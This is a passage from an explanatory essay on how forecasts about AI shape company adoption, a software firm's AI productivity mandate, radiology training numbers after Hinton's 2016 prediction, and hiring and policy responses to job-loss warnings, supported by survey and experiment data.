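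McKinsey's figures are high partly because more than a third of its respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, whereas most American firms are small. At organisations below $1 billion, the share scaling up AI agents stayed at 22%. Firms that answer "yes" in the Census survey can also be using AI very little. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three business functions or fewer.

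The profit figure had not changed since 2025, although many more large organisations were using agents. It counts people who report any effect on profit, so it would not rise if a company's gain grew from 1% of profit to 3%. But the share reporting the larger effect also stayed at about 6%.

### A company that promised to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers that the company would use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. It would measure productivity by the number of accepted *pull requests* (proposed changes to the code) per engineer per month. There is no record that a forecast prompted the email, but it shows what can happen in the later steps of the chain, after a company has made a promise. A study by He and colleagues examined the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

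The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the email went out, but a developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, developers who adopted AI were producing about 1.46 times as much as before, compared with colleagues in the same months whose AI use had not changed. Two other statistical methods gave smaller average effects, neither significant at the usual 5% level. The email may still have mattered a great deal, because it set off the wave in which most developers started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

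The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target for pull requests gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the extra use and extra code were real. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to roughly $19. Each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%.

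The company was unusually well placed to succeed because it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Its records can't show whether customers paid more for the additional software.

### More code than finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of *commits* (recorded sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the finished versions offered to users, rose by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, developers published more new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase.

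Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which people have to review and complete what AI produces. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between the two, which means that more AI output is a poor replacement for human effort. If both count equally at the start (our assumption), the output of one stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is what the AI-assisted stage supplies and *H* is the human effort at the next. With both at 1, output is 1. Doubling *X* raises output by only 21%, and an unlimited supply of *X* would raise it by 26%, unless people also did more or better work. With several such stages in a row, even less of the original gain reaches the customer.

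The data come mainly from public projects and leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves. Apps may also need more time to find users. Still, a forecast that AI will write most of a company's code could be right even if the company doesn't have much more to sell as a result.

### Expectations or better products

AI products improved while companies were buying more of them, so the growth in adoption alone can't show what forecasts contributed. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of new models from the effect of growing use inside the software company. They looked for jumps in output after three model releases, then ran the same test for a date in August 2025 when no new model had come out. The effect seemed as large as it was for the real releases, so the method was picking up a general upward trend.

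Companies' plans to use AI do not show how much forecasts influenced them. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of American firms said in early 2025 that they planned to use AI in the next six months, and roughly that share were using it by midyear. The firms seem to have known their own intentions, but they may have formed them after reading forecasts, trying a good product, or both.

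Randomised experiments separate the effect of expectations from the effect of the products themselves, because informed and uninformed firms can buy the same products. Menkhoff's result is therefore evidence that expectations alone can lead some companies to adopt AI. But no experiment has tested a forecast by Gartner or PwC in this way, and none shows how much of the overall growth in adoption came from expectations.

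### Spending, use and profit

Forecasts can more easily lead companies to buy AI than to profit from it, because a company can simply decide to buy AI and order its staff to use it. To make a profit, it also needs the work to be worth more than the AI costs, and it needs to keep some of the gain, which competition may prevent. When Menkhoff told firms how many of their competitors used AI, those that already used it cut their prices. A high adoption figure can therefore encourage one company to buy AI and reduce what another earns from it.

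Forecasts can easily raise expectations of profit. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, showed randomly chosen German tax advisers expert estimates of how much of their profession's work computers could do, such as 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers. Those who saw the estimates expected higher revenue and profit and became more open to adopting AI. German tax advisers mostly charge fixed fees, so the extra money would have to come from serving more clients. The researchers measured expected profits, and it is unclear whether the advisers will find those clients.

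The table gives readings for a widely believed forecast that companies will adopt AI quickly, assessed one or two years after the forecast was made. The sizes are estimates based on judgement.

| Outcome | Net dependence | Gross dependence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | positive, small to moderate | moderate | an experiment on investment plans, with mixed results elsewhere |
| Use of AI | positive, probably smaller than for spending | moderate | an experiment that tracked adoption for a year, and a dated record of a company mandate |
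| Profit from AI | uncertain sign, close to zero | small to moderate | argument only |

Operating costs could slow spending on AI, since a fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that these had limited their organisations' use of it. Managers who expect AI to replace their staff may also resist it. Some of the new spending replaces other purchases, since 32% of respondents said that their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it. The effect on profit could become positive over a longer period if companies learn from early purchases how to make AI worthwhile, as happened with computers after companies reorganised their work around them. But a forecast that persuades many companies to buy AI before they know how to use it could also leave them with extra costs and no benefit.

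## The prediction that AI would replace radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. The United States now has too few radiologists, and many people think the prediction that AI would replace them scared students away from the specialty. A company can buy AI tools within months of reading a forecast, but a medical student who chooses a specialty may not practise it for another six or seven years. If a forecast scares students away from a profession, the shortage will not appear until years later.

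Hinton's prediction and the headlines that followed it put some students off radiology. But almost every training place was still filled, so the prediction probably explains little more than 1% of the country's radiology vacancies, and perhaps none.

### What Hinton said

The New Republic (2024) quotes Hinton as telling a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists. He said it might take ten years, and that there were already plenty of radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depended on hospitals, regulators and the rest of a radiologist's job, which Hinton knew much less about.

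In 2023 Hinton said AI would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expected radiologists to work with AI and become much more efficient. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he said he was off by about a factor of three, which would turn five years into fifteen.

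*The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent*, a blog post by the company Marit Health, makes the strongest version of the popular claim: "The prediction didn't prevent a shortage, it caused one." The trainee radiologist who wrote the New Republic article offers some support, reporting that at least a few people they know chose other careers because of such predictions.

### How a forecast of low demand can cause a shortage

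Economists use the *cobweb model* for markets in which supply responds to today's conditions but arrives years later. In an invented example, hospitals need 1,000 radiologists, 50 retire each year, and 50 students start a six-year training course each year. A famous scientist then predicts that AI will do the work, and for three years only 40 students start each year. Demand doesn't change. Later, 60 students start in any year that follows a shortage.

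| Years after the forecast | Radiologists | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | the students who stayed away would not have finished training yet |
| 8 | 970 | the three small classes have replaced larger numbers of retirees |
| 15 | 1,000 | larger classes, attracted by the shortage, have filled the gap |
| 21 | 1,060 | students who enrolled before the gap closed have kept arriving |

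Three years of mistaken pessimism lead to a shortage of 30 radiologists and then a surplus of 60. Because people act on the forecast of a surplus, it stays false for more than a decade before the surplus comes. A forecast of fewer radiologists would have come true by year 8. A shortage also gives hospitals more reason to buy AI, which could help the original prediction about the technology come true.

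The model assumes that fewer willing students means fewer trainees. But if 80 students compete for 50 places and a forecast scares off 15, the remaining 65 can still fill every place. Whether Hinton could have caused a shortage therefore depends on how far applicants outnumbered places.

### What students told researchers

In March 2018 Bo Gong of the University of British Columbia and colleagues surveyed students at all 17 Canadian medical schools and received 322 responses. Ridley's *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?* reports that radiology was the first choice of 70 students, but 84 said it would be if they could ignore AI. The difference of 14 is a sixth of the 84, which matches the study's best-known finding, that anxiety about AI discouraged one in six potential radiologists. It is only about 4% of everyone who answered. Of the 133 students who had radiology among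 their top three choices, only 29% expected AI to replace radiologists altogether, while 68% thought it would reduce demand for them.

AuntMinnie's *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* reports that in an American survey of 463 students, 17.7% ranked radiology first and 21.4% would have done so without AI, again a loss of about one in six. But only 5.9% of final-year students at American MD-granting schools applied for diagnostic radiology in 2023, so people interested in the specialty were evidently much more likely to answer the survey. Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* describes a third study, which recruited more than 150 students from radiology interest groups. Nearly half said AI had made them less enthusiastic about radiology, though they still belonged to the groups.

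Atalay, Baird and colleagues surveyed students at one medical school in 2017 and 2021 for *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on Residency Selection by Medical Students* (2022). In both years, 23% of students ruled out radiology because they thought new technology would make it obsolete. In the one class that answered both surveys, the share who expected technology to reduce radiologists' job prospects rose from 50% to 71%, but the share who ruled out the specialty rose only from 20% to 23%.

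Some medical trainees still worry about AI's effect on radiology. RT Medical summarises a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian medical students and residents, in which only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty. Among those drawn to radiology, 33% said AI discouraged them and 13% said it encouraged them. People who expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists were half as likely to be interested in the specialty. This doesn't show that the belief put them off, since those who never wanted to be radiologists may find it easier to believe that demand will fall.

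In answer to a multiple-choice question, 33% of 1,184 German, Swiss and Austrian students chose AI as something they thought put medical students off radiology, and 62% chose the lack of contact with patients. *Counting coins in the dark* (Seng, Breit and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI discouraged the 33% themselves, but the question was about medical students in general. Only 1.7% of the students at the universities contacted took part.

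### What students did

In their final year, American medical students apply for specialist training. They and the programmes then rank each other, and every March an algorithm assigns the places in a process called the match.

Students had lost interest in radiology well before 2016. *How Competitive Is the Match for Radiology Residency?* put the share of American final-year students who preferred it at almost 7% in 2009 and 4.8% in 2013. By 2015 it was 3.8%, the lowest in 25 years, according to a post by Marit Health. In May 2015, Shi's *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor* reported that 55 of 166 programmes had failed to fill their places. Heitkamp, Gupta and Patel attribute the slump to the recession, uncertainty about the Affordable Care Act, and cuts to imaging payments from Medicare (the government's health insurance, mainly for older people). The slump lasted seven years from 2009,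 so it was ending around the time Hinton spoke.

Over the next two years, radiology became more popular. *Trends in radiology applications over time*, a post on a forum for medical students, reproduces the official counts, which rose from 1,402 applicants in the 2016 match to 1,659 in 2018. *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates* (Futela, Malhotra and colleagues, February 2026) also found that competition for places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, with no consistent trend afterwards. The job market may explain the recovery. AuntMinnie's *Is demand for radiologists rising?* reports that the recruitment firm Merritt Hawkins was getting nearly four times as many requests for radiologists as at the low point of 2013–14. Interest might have risen even faster without Hinton's prediction.

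The table shows how many diagnostic radiology places went unfilled in the match. The first two rows come from the forum post and the next four from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. The rest are sums of the figures in AuntMinnie (2026).

| Match | Places | Left empty |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,168 | 54 |
| 2017 | 1,090 | 22 |
| 2018 | 1,099 | 10 |
| 2019 | 1,117 | 18 |
| 2020 | 1,146 | 35 |
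| 2021 | 1,139 | 17 |
| 2022 | 1,155 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1,176 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1,186 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1,236 | 20 |
| 2026 | 1,268 | 30 |

The 2016 match left more radiology places empty than any since, but students had applied for it in late 2015, before Hinton's talk. From 2018 to 2025, about 1.1% of radiology places were empty after the first round, and programmes could still fill those in a second. By contrast, when students were avoiding emergency medicine in 2023, it had 554 empty places, 18% of its total, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025).

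The years 2019 and 2020 fit the popular claim best. The number of applicants fell by 17% in two years, to 1,378, as students who had been early in medical school when Hinton spoke reached their final year. Only 1,119 of the 2020 applicants preferred radiology to other specialties, slightly fewer than the number of places. But the tough competition of 2018 could also have deterred applicants. Applications later recovered, reaching a record in 2023, according to Radiology Business (2023).

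The surveys can be right about how many students AI discouraged, but the supply of radiologists depends on how many training places stayed empty as a result, and nearly all were filled. Suppose AI put off one potential applicant in six in 2018. Without AI, there would have been about 1,990 applicants instead of 1,659. Those extra 330 people could have added at most ten trainees, because only ten places were empty. The rest could have got in only by taking places from other applicants.

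### The fall in applicants since 2023

The number of applicants to the main type of radiology programme has since fallen from 2,014 in 2023 to 1,741 in 2026. A fall in applicants across medicine doesn't explain this. By APDR's figures, which count applications rather than final rankings, radiology had 15.5% fewer applicants in the 2026 cycle than in 2023, while applicants to all specialties fell by about 2%.

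In 2025, Francis Deng, a radiologist who studies the residency match, gave Radiology Business two possible reasons for the fall in applicants. The first was that only about 81% of final-year American MD students who applied in 2023 got a radiology place, the lowest rate since 2001, which probably deterred weaker candidates and those for whom radiology was a second choice. The second was that students were uncertain about AI, especially now that large language models could interpret images. He was guessing, and the match figures can't separate the two explanations. Deng put the success rate for the same group at 93% in 2025, so if the first explanation is right, applicants should return as they notice that places have become easier to get.

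Whatever the reason, these students didn't cause today's shortage. Someone who matched in 2024 would normally spend a year in general medicine and four in radiology, finishing in 2029 at the earliest. The programmes have also kept expanding. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports a record 1,478 places in diagnostic and interventional radiology, 5% more than the year before.

### Other limits on the number of radiologists

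Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists applied most directly to training programmes. They could have reduced the supply of new radiologists far more than nervous students could, since closing a tenth of their places would have removed over a hundred trainees a year. Instead, they offered 15% more places in 2026 than in 2018.

Radiology training might have expanded faster with more money. Medicare pays for much of specialist training, and in 1997 Congress froze the number of places it funds. Marit Health reports that the number did not increase meaningfully until 2021, and that only six of the first 200 new places went to diagnostic radiology. Diagnostic Imaging reported in 2007 that places in radiology were growing more slowly than in several other specialties. Hinton's later prediction may have led hospitals and officials to favour other specialties, but there is no record of this.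 During the slump, radiologists had considered training fewer people. Diagnostic Imaging's *Are we training too many radiologists?* included a warning that this could lead to a shortage like England's.

Meanwhile, doctors ordered many more scans. A study of 167 American practices, which Marit Health cites, found that they read 31% more scans in early 2024 than six years earlier. The average radiologist read 49 scans a day at both times. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, quotes an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the country grew by only about 10% in ten years. (The practices in the study may have grown faster than the rest.)

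AI has not replaced radiologists. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect only one problem in one type of image, and their accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital where they weren't trained. The US Food and Drug Administration sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers won't cover it. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

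Radiologists also do other work. One study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the average included teaching and hands-on procedures that many radiologists don't do, so the typical figure is probably higher. Hospitals would still have needed radiologists for all these reasons if no student had heard Hinton's prediction.

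### How much of the shortage the forecast explains

By May 2026, doctors from the 2017 to 2020 matches would normally have finished their radiology training. Those four matches left 85 training places empty. If Hinton's prediction caused all 85 to go unfilled, and nobody filled them later, it would have left the country 85 radiologists short. RadBoard, a recruitment site for radiologists, counted 7,469 job postings that month, so the prediction would account for 1.1% of them. If only the 1,470 postings open for more than 60 days count as real vacancies, the figure is still below 6%.

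Both percentages are high estimates, because 54 places went unfilled even in the last match that Hinton could not have influenced. However, the calculation leaves out any places that hospitals decided not to create because of AI, and any radiologists who retired early. It also applies only to the United States. In a country where training places outnumber applicants, each student who chooses another specialty could mean one fewer radiologist.

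The outcome to judge is whether there would be a surplus of radiologists. Hinton's prediction reached a large share of medical students, and the surveys suggest that it and later warnings discouraged a substantial minority of those interested in radiology. The students had almost no leverage, however, because others took their places. The training programmes had leverage but didn't act on the advice. Net dependence is therefore slightly negative, and gross dependence is small. The match records are strong evidence that the effect on trainee numbers was small, but the negative sign is inferred from what students said they would do.

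A similar prediction could have more effect now. In 2026, 1,741 people applied for the 1,083 places in the main type of programme. The number of applicants would have to fall by more than a third to drop below the number of places. Some places would go empty before then, as happened in 2020, because many applicants prefer another specialty.

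## Job-loss estimates, public policy and hiring

Employers have more power than students to make a forecast of job losses come true, and they can do so before AI is able to do the work. When fear of AI put a student off radiology, another student usually took the training place, but if an employer decides not to create a junior job because AI may soon do the work, nobody can take it.

Many companies say in surveys that AI has led them to hire fewer people, sometimes because of what they expect it to do rather than what it already does. The surveys differ widely on how many existing jobs companies have cut. Warnings about job losses change some people's views on taxes and benefits, but most policies under discussion would help people who lose their jobs without changing how many do.

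### The 47% of jobs at risk

Much of the debate about automation goes back to the estimate in *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine-learning researchers, read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled one automatable only if they thought computers could do all of its tasks. They then described 702 occupations by nine scores for things that were difficult for computers, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. An algorithm learned from the 70 labelled occupations how the scores related to the labels, and gave each of the 702 a probability of automation. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

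To test the algorithm, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the other half. It got 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The labels therefore fitted the occupations' scores well, but the researchers' opinions about what computers could do might still have been wrong.

The 47% measures *technical exposure*, the share of people whose occupations machines might be able to take over. A forecast of job losses also needs a date and must allow for costs, laws and new kinds of work. Observed losses are those statisticians count afterwards. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) objected that readers had taken their figure to mean an "employment apocalypse" and said that it wasn't even a prediction. They noted that agriculture employed over 40% of the workforce in 1900 and employs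 less than 2% now, so a similar study in 1900 might have produced a similar figure. But their first paper had contributed to the confusion by describing the high-risk jobs as automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" and suggesting that the probabilities could be read as a rough timeline.

Two later studies that built on the same labels put the share at 9% and 14%. The gap depends partly on the cutoff researchers choose. The 14% figure, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), includes only the jobs at highest risk. The OECD gave another 32% of jobs a probability between 50% and 70%, so a cutoff of 50% would have raised its figure to 46%.

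### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei, by contrast, did forecast losses. In May 2025 he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). That puts the losses between May 2026 and May 2030, though "could" leaves their probability open. He hoped his warning would prompt governments and other AI companies to prepare, so he would presumably be glad if readers acted on it and prevented the losses.

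Amodei's later statements suggest different outcomes for workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automated 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2% in June, and that he didn't expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. An unemployment rate of even 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work. An employer or official can therefore cite people at Anthropic to justify either preparing urgently or waiting.

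### Experiments on policy views

A job-loss forecast could change government policy by changing what voters want. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tested this in spring 2022 on 4,284 American workers. On average, the workers put their chance of losing their jobs to automation within ten years at 35%. The researchers told a random half of them the average estimate that workers in similar jobs had given in an earlier survey. The figure was good or bad news depending on whether a worker's own estimate had been above or below it.

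People who saw a figure at least 50 percentage points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate four points higher than the control group did. They also rated their chance of joining or staying in a union 9.3 points higher. But seeing the figure had no effect on their plans to retrain or change occupation. In the control group, workers who were more afraid of automation were much more likely to plan such changes. Someone relying on an ordinary survey could therefore have wrongly concluded that frightening people makes them retrain.

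Such large surprises were unusual. About 55% of the informed workers received bad news and the rest good news, and on average the figure they were given was only 2.4 points above their own guess. Golin and Rauh estimate that 100 points of bad news raises support for redistribution by 0.22 standard deviations. On that estimate, the average surprise raised support by only about 0.005 standard deviations, although some individuals changed their views a good deal.

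In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) tested the effect of reassurance. In 2019 they surveyed 5,147 people in the United States and Germany and told some of them about research that had found no overall job losses from robots. The information reduced worry about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations but had no average effect on the policies people wanted. Support for government action fell among people who expected technology to make human work more valuable and rose somewhat among those who expected little change. Pessimists worried less about unemployment, but their policy views stayed the same.

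Arntz and colleagues offer a speculative explanation for why good news would make some people want more government action. People who think a problem is too big for governments to solve may see more point in a policy once the problem looks smaller.

Because these opposite reactions largely cancel, the average effect can be near zero even when the effect on each group is larger. If optimists and neutral people vote for different parties, the same information could make one party propose a retraining programme and the other oppose it.

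An average effect of zero does not always hide opposing reactions, however. For *Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022), 2,977 Americans read a news story about a food company that laid off a fifth of its staff. Some versions said machines would replace the workers, while another gave no cause. Reading that machines were the cause did not change average support for retraining, financial help, taxes on companies, tariffs or limits on immigration. It made people more worried about American jobs in general but not about their own, and more inclined to think the company's decision was justified. Because everyone read about layoffs, the experiment can't show how a warning of job losses affects people compared with no warning. Close to 75% of participants also already supported retraining and financial help, which left limited room for an increase.

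In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and the rest read none. Among those who read none, 64% thought that politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4 and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

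People changed their opinions more readily than they took action. The researchers also gave all participants a choice of three real petitions to sign. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign one, while the optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3 and 3.5 points respectively. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign.

Here, too, the reaction depended on what people already believed, but the statements mostly weakened those beliefs. The pessimistic statement made people mention job losses more often, mainly among participants who had started out optimistic. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could easily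 have missed an effect half as large as the original, but a single warning evidently doesn't have much effect for long. Years of repeated warnings might have a more lasting effect, but both this experiment and the earlier one with AI timelines of 2026, 2030 and 2060 measured reactions to a single text.

### Employers who act early

Employers can act on forecasts about AI without waiting for a vote on policy. In the article that carried Amodei's warning, Axios disclosed that it already asked its managers to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before it approved the hire. The warning can't have caused this rule, which predated the article, but the rule shows how an expectation about AI can prevent a job from being created. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike had also cited AI's effect on every industry as a reason for cutting 500 jobs, 5% of its staff.

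The best evidence of early cuts comes from a survey of executives in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026), which found that companies were reducing staff in anticipation of what AI might soon do. The table compares the survey's results, as reported in The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, with figures from three other sources: the New York Fed (reported in TechRadar's *The AI layoffs may have finally ended*), the British standards body BSI (reported in ITPro's *Businesses cutting jobs for AI risk undermining future talent*), and Anthropic's interviews with its American business customers (reported in Neely, 2026, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*).

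| Who answered | Existing jobs | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1,006 executives (Davenport and Srinivasan) | 39% made low to moderate cuts and 21% large cuts, in anticipation of AI | another 29% were hiring less, in anticipation of AI |
| Service firms that use AI (New York Fed) | 4% laid people off because of AI in the past six months | 15% were hiring less because of AI, and about 13% were hiring more |
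| 1,287 business leaders (BSI) | 54% said AI was helping to reduce staff | 49% said AI had already reduced entry-level openings |
| 58 Anthropic customers | two described somebody losing a job | two-thirds were hiring less because of AI |

Estimates of the share of companies that cut jobs range from about 3% to 60%, partly because the questions differ. The New York Fed asked about layoffs in the past six months, whereas a "headcount reduction" can include jobs left unfilled after people resigned. Executives may also mention AI to look modern. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* raises the possibility that companies use AI as an excuse for layoffs they would have made anyway. S&P Global concludes that AI alone can't explain recent staff reductions and that other causes were often at least as important.

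Only Davenport and Srinivasan's figures are specifically about anticipation. Some of Anthropic's customers were hiring less because AI was already doing the work. Neely describes a company that cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after an AI agent took over the checking. That company was responding to a product and might have done the same without any forecasts.

### How a hiring freeze could make the forecast come true

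A company that isn't sure what AI will do next year has a reason to postpone hiring, because it is easier to hire someone later than to dismiss them. If a company with 100 junior employees loses a fifth of them each year to departures and promotions, and stops hiring, it will have 80 after one year, 64 after two and 51 after three. It will have eliminated almost half of its entry-level jobs without firing anyone, and without AI doing any of the work. If most employers did this, Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs could nearly come true because of their expectations alone.

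Whether the forecast stayed true would depend on whether AI could do the work. If it couldn't, the remaining employees would have too much to do and the company would have to hire again. The forecast would then look right if judged in year three but might look wrong if judged in year eight. In the meantime, other employers could hire the people the company had passed over, perhaps for lower pay, which would reduce the effect on total employment. The 13% of service firms that hired more people because of AI may be doing some of this.

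Early job cuts may also fail to raise a company's returns. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner study in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) argue that layoffs make the remaining employees more hostile to AI, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the strongest predictors of whether it makes a company more productive. If they are right, a company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work will take longer to get AI to do it.

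In a Mercer survey described by Tom's Hardware, 99% of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce staff at least somewhat within two years. Yet American employers announced 617,189 job cuts from January to October 2026, 44% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Survey* (2026). This decline is hard to reconcile with a wave of layoffs in anticipation of AI, but it fits better with hiring freezes, which aren't counted as job cuts.

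### Young workers in exposed jobs

A slowdown in hiring should affect young people first. Economists have observed such a slowdown but disagree about whether AI caused it. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, though they found no widespread displacement. McCrory agrees that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has softened. But he found that unemployment had risen no faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than among other workers.

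Both findings can be right. American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate looking for a first job as an analyst isn't counted as an unemployed analyst. A graduate who works in a café instead isn't counted as unemployed at all. Unemployment by occupation is therefore a poor measure of a hiring freeze.

One rival explanation is that companies overhired after the pandemic and then cut back. Another is that higher interest rates made them cautious about expanding. Overhiring and higher rates both strongly affected technology companies, which employ many people in jobs exposed to AI, so a slump in the industry could look like an effect of AI. Researchers can remove part of this problem by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same company, where finances and borrowing costs are the same.

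That comparison can't show whether AI was doing the young workers' tasks or employers merely expected it to. Managers who read that AI will soon replace junior programmers will hire fewer of them and the usual number of receptionists, the same pattern that real automation would produce. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether companies that hired fewer juniors were using AI heavily for the same tasks and still completing as much work. An employment gap that appeared before heavy use of AI would suggest that employers were acting on expectations, as would a recovery in hiring after AI had disappointed them.

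### Students choosing a subject

Axios reports a suggestion that some jobs are so vulnerable that people should reconsider their career path now. Golin and Rauh found no effect on retraining in their experiment, but the participants were workers aged 24 to 54. Students could respond more easily because they have less to lose by changing direction, so the result may not apply to them.

But they have little time to affect Amodei's forecast. A student who began a four-year degree in autumn 2025, a few months after the warning, will graduate in 2029, and the forecast period ends in May 2030. American students can often change their major after a year or two, so some already at university could respond sooner.

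Students' choices could also move the outcome in either direction. If fewer people study accounting, fewer graduates will compete for the remaining jobs, and unemployment among them will be lower than Amodei feared. But employers who can't find accountants have to offer higher pay, which gives them more reason to buy AI and eliminate the jobs. Many university courses also lack radiology's surplus of applicants, so a warning could reduce the number of graduates by more than the one about radiology reduced the number of radiologists.

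A fall in enrolment after a forecast of job losses would not show that students had acted on the forecast. They may have been responding to how few entry-level jobs companies were advertising, or to what last year's graduates told them. If employers cut those jobs because they had read a forecast, the forecast could influence students who had never heard of it.

### Laws meant to prevent or soften job losses

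Amodei called for better-informed legislators, retraining and perhaps a "token tax" that would give governments about 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model. By June 2026 he was also calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Most of these policies would make losing a job less damaging but leave the number of entry-level jobs roughly as it was. A basic income could lower the unemployment rate without creating any jobs, because statisticians don't count people who stop looking for work as unemployed.

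A company that expects AI to save it half of a salary is unlikely to change its mind because a token tax raises the price by 3%. Axios reports that such a tax could eventually raise trillions of dollars. A 3% tax would raise $1 trillion only if AI companies had revenue of about $33 trillion, roughly the annual output of the American economy.

Laws about dismissal look more relevant. In 2026, California considered limits on firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. Such a rule determines who makes the decision, so a manager can still close a department because AI will do its work. It also has no effect on a hiring freeze, which dismisses nobody. If employers thought the rule made firing riskier, they might hire fewer people, which would move the outcome towards the forecast. A law could save more jobs by requiring a human to do certain work, as Medicare's payment rules do for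 reading scans, but those rules existed before anyone predicted the end of radiology.

Unions might slow job losses more directly by negotiating over who does the work. Golin and Rauh's result suggests that alarming news makes people keener to join a union, though the study measured only intentions.

Politicians may have had little to gain from talking about AI. Battiston and colleagues argue that their results help explain why parties had said so little about it, because raising the subject changed opinions without persuading more people to sign a petition. Since they collected their data in 2024, data centres have become a political issue in Texas, but mainly because of the power and water they use.

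### The reading for employers, students and governments

The table applies the yardstick to a forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030. The sizes in the table are judgements, and it leaves out any job losses caused by worried consumers spending less.

| Readers | Net dependence | Gross dependence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | positive, small to moderate | moderate | dated surveys in which executives give AI's potential as a reason, argument for the influence of any published forecast |
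| Students | uncertain sign, close to zero | small | argument only |
| Governments | probably negative, close to zero | small so far, potentially large | experiments on voters' opinions, argument for the effect on jobs |

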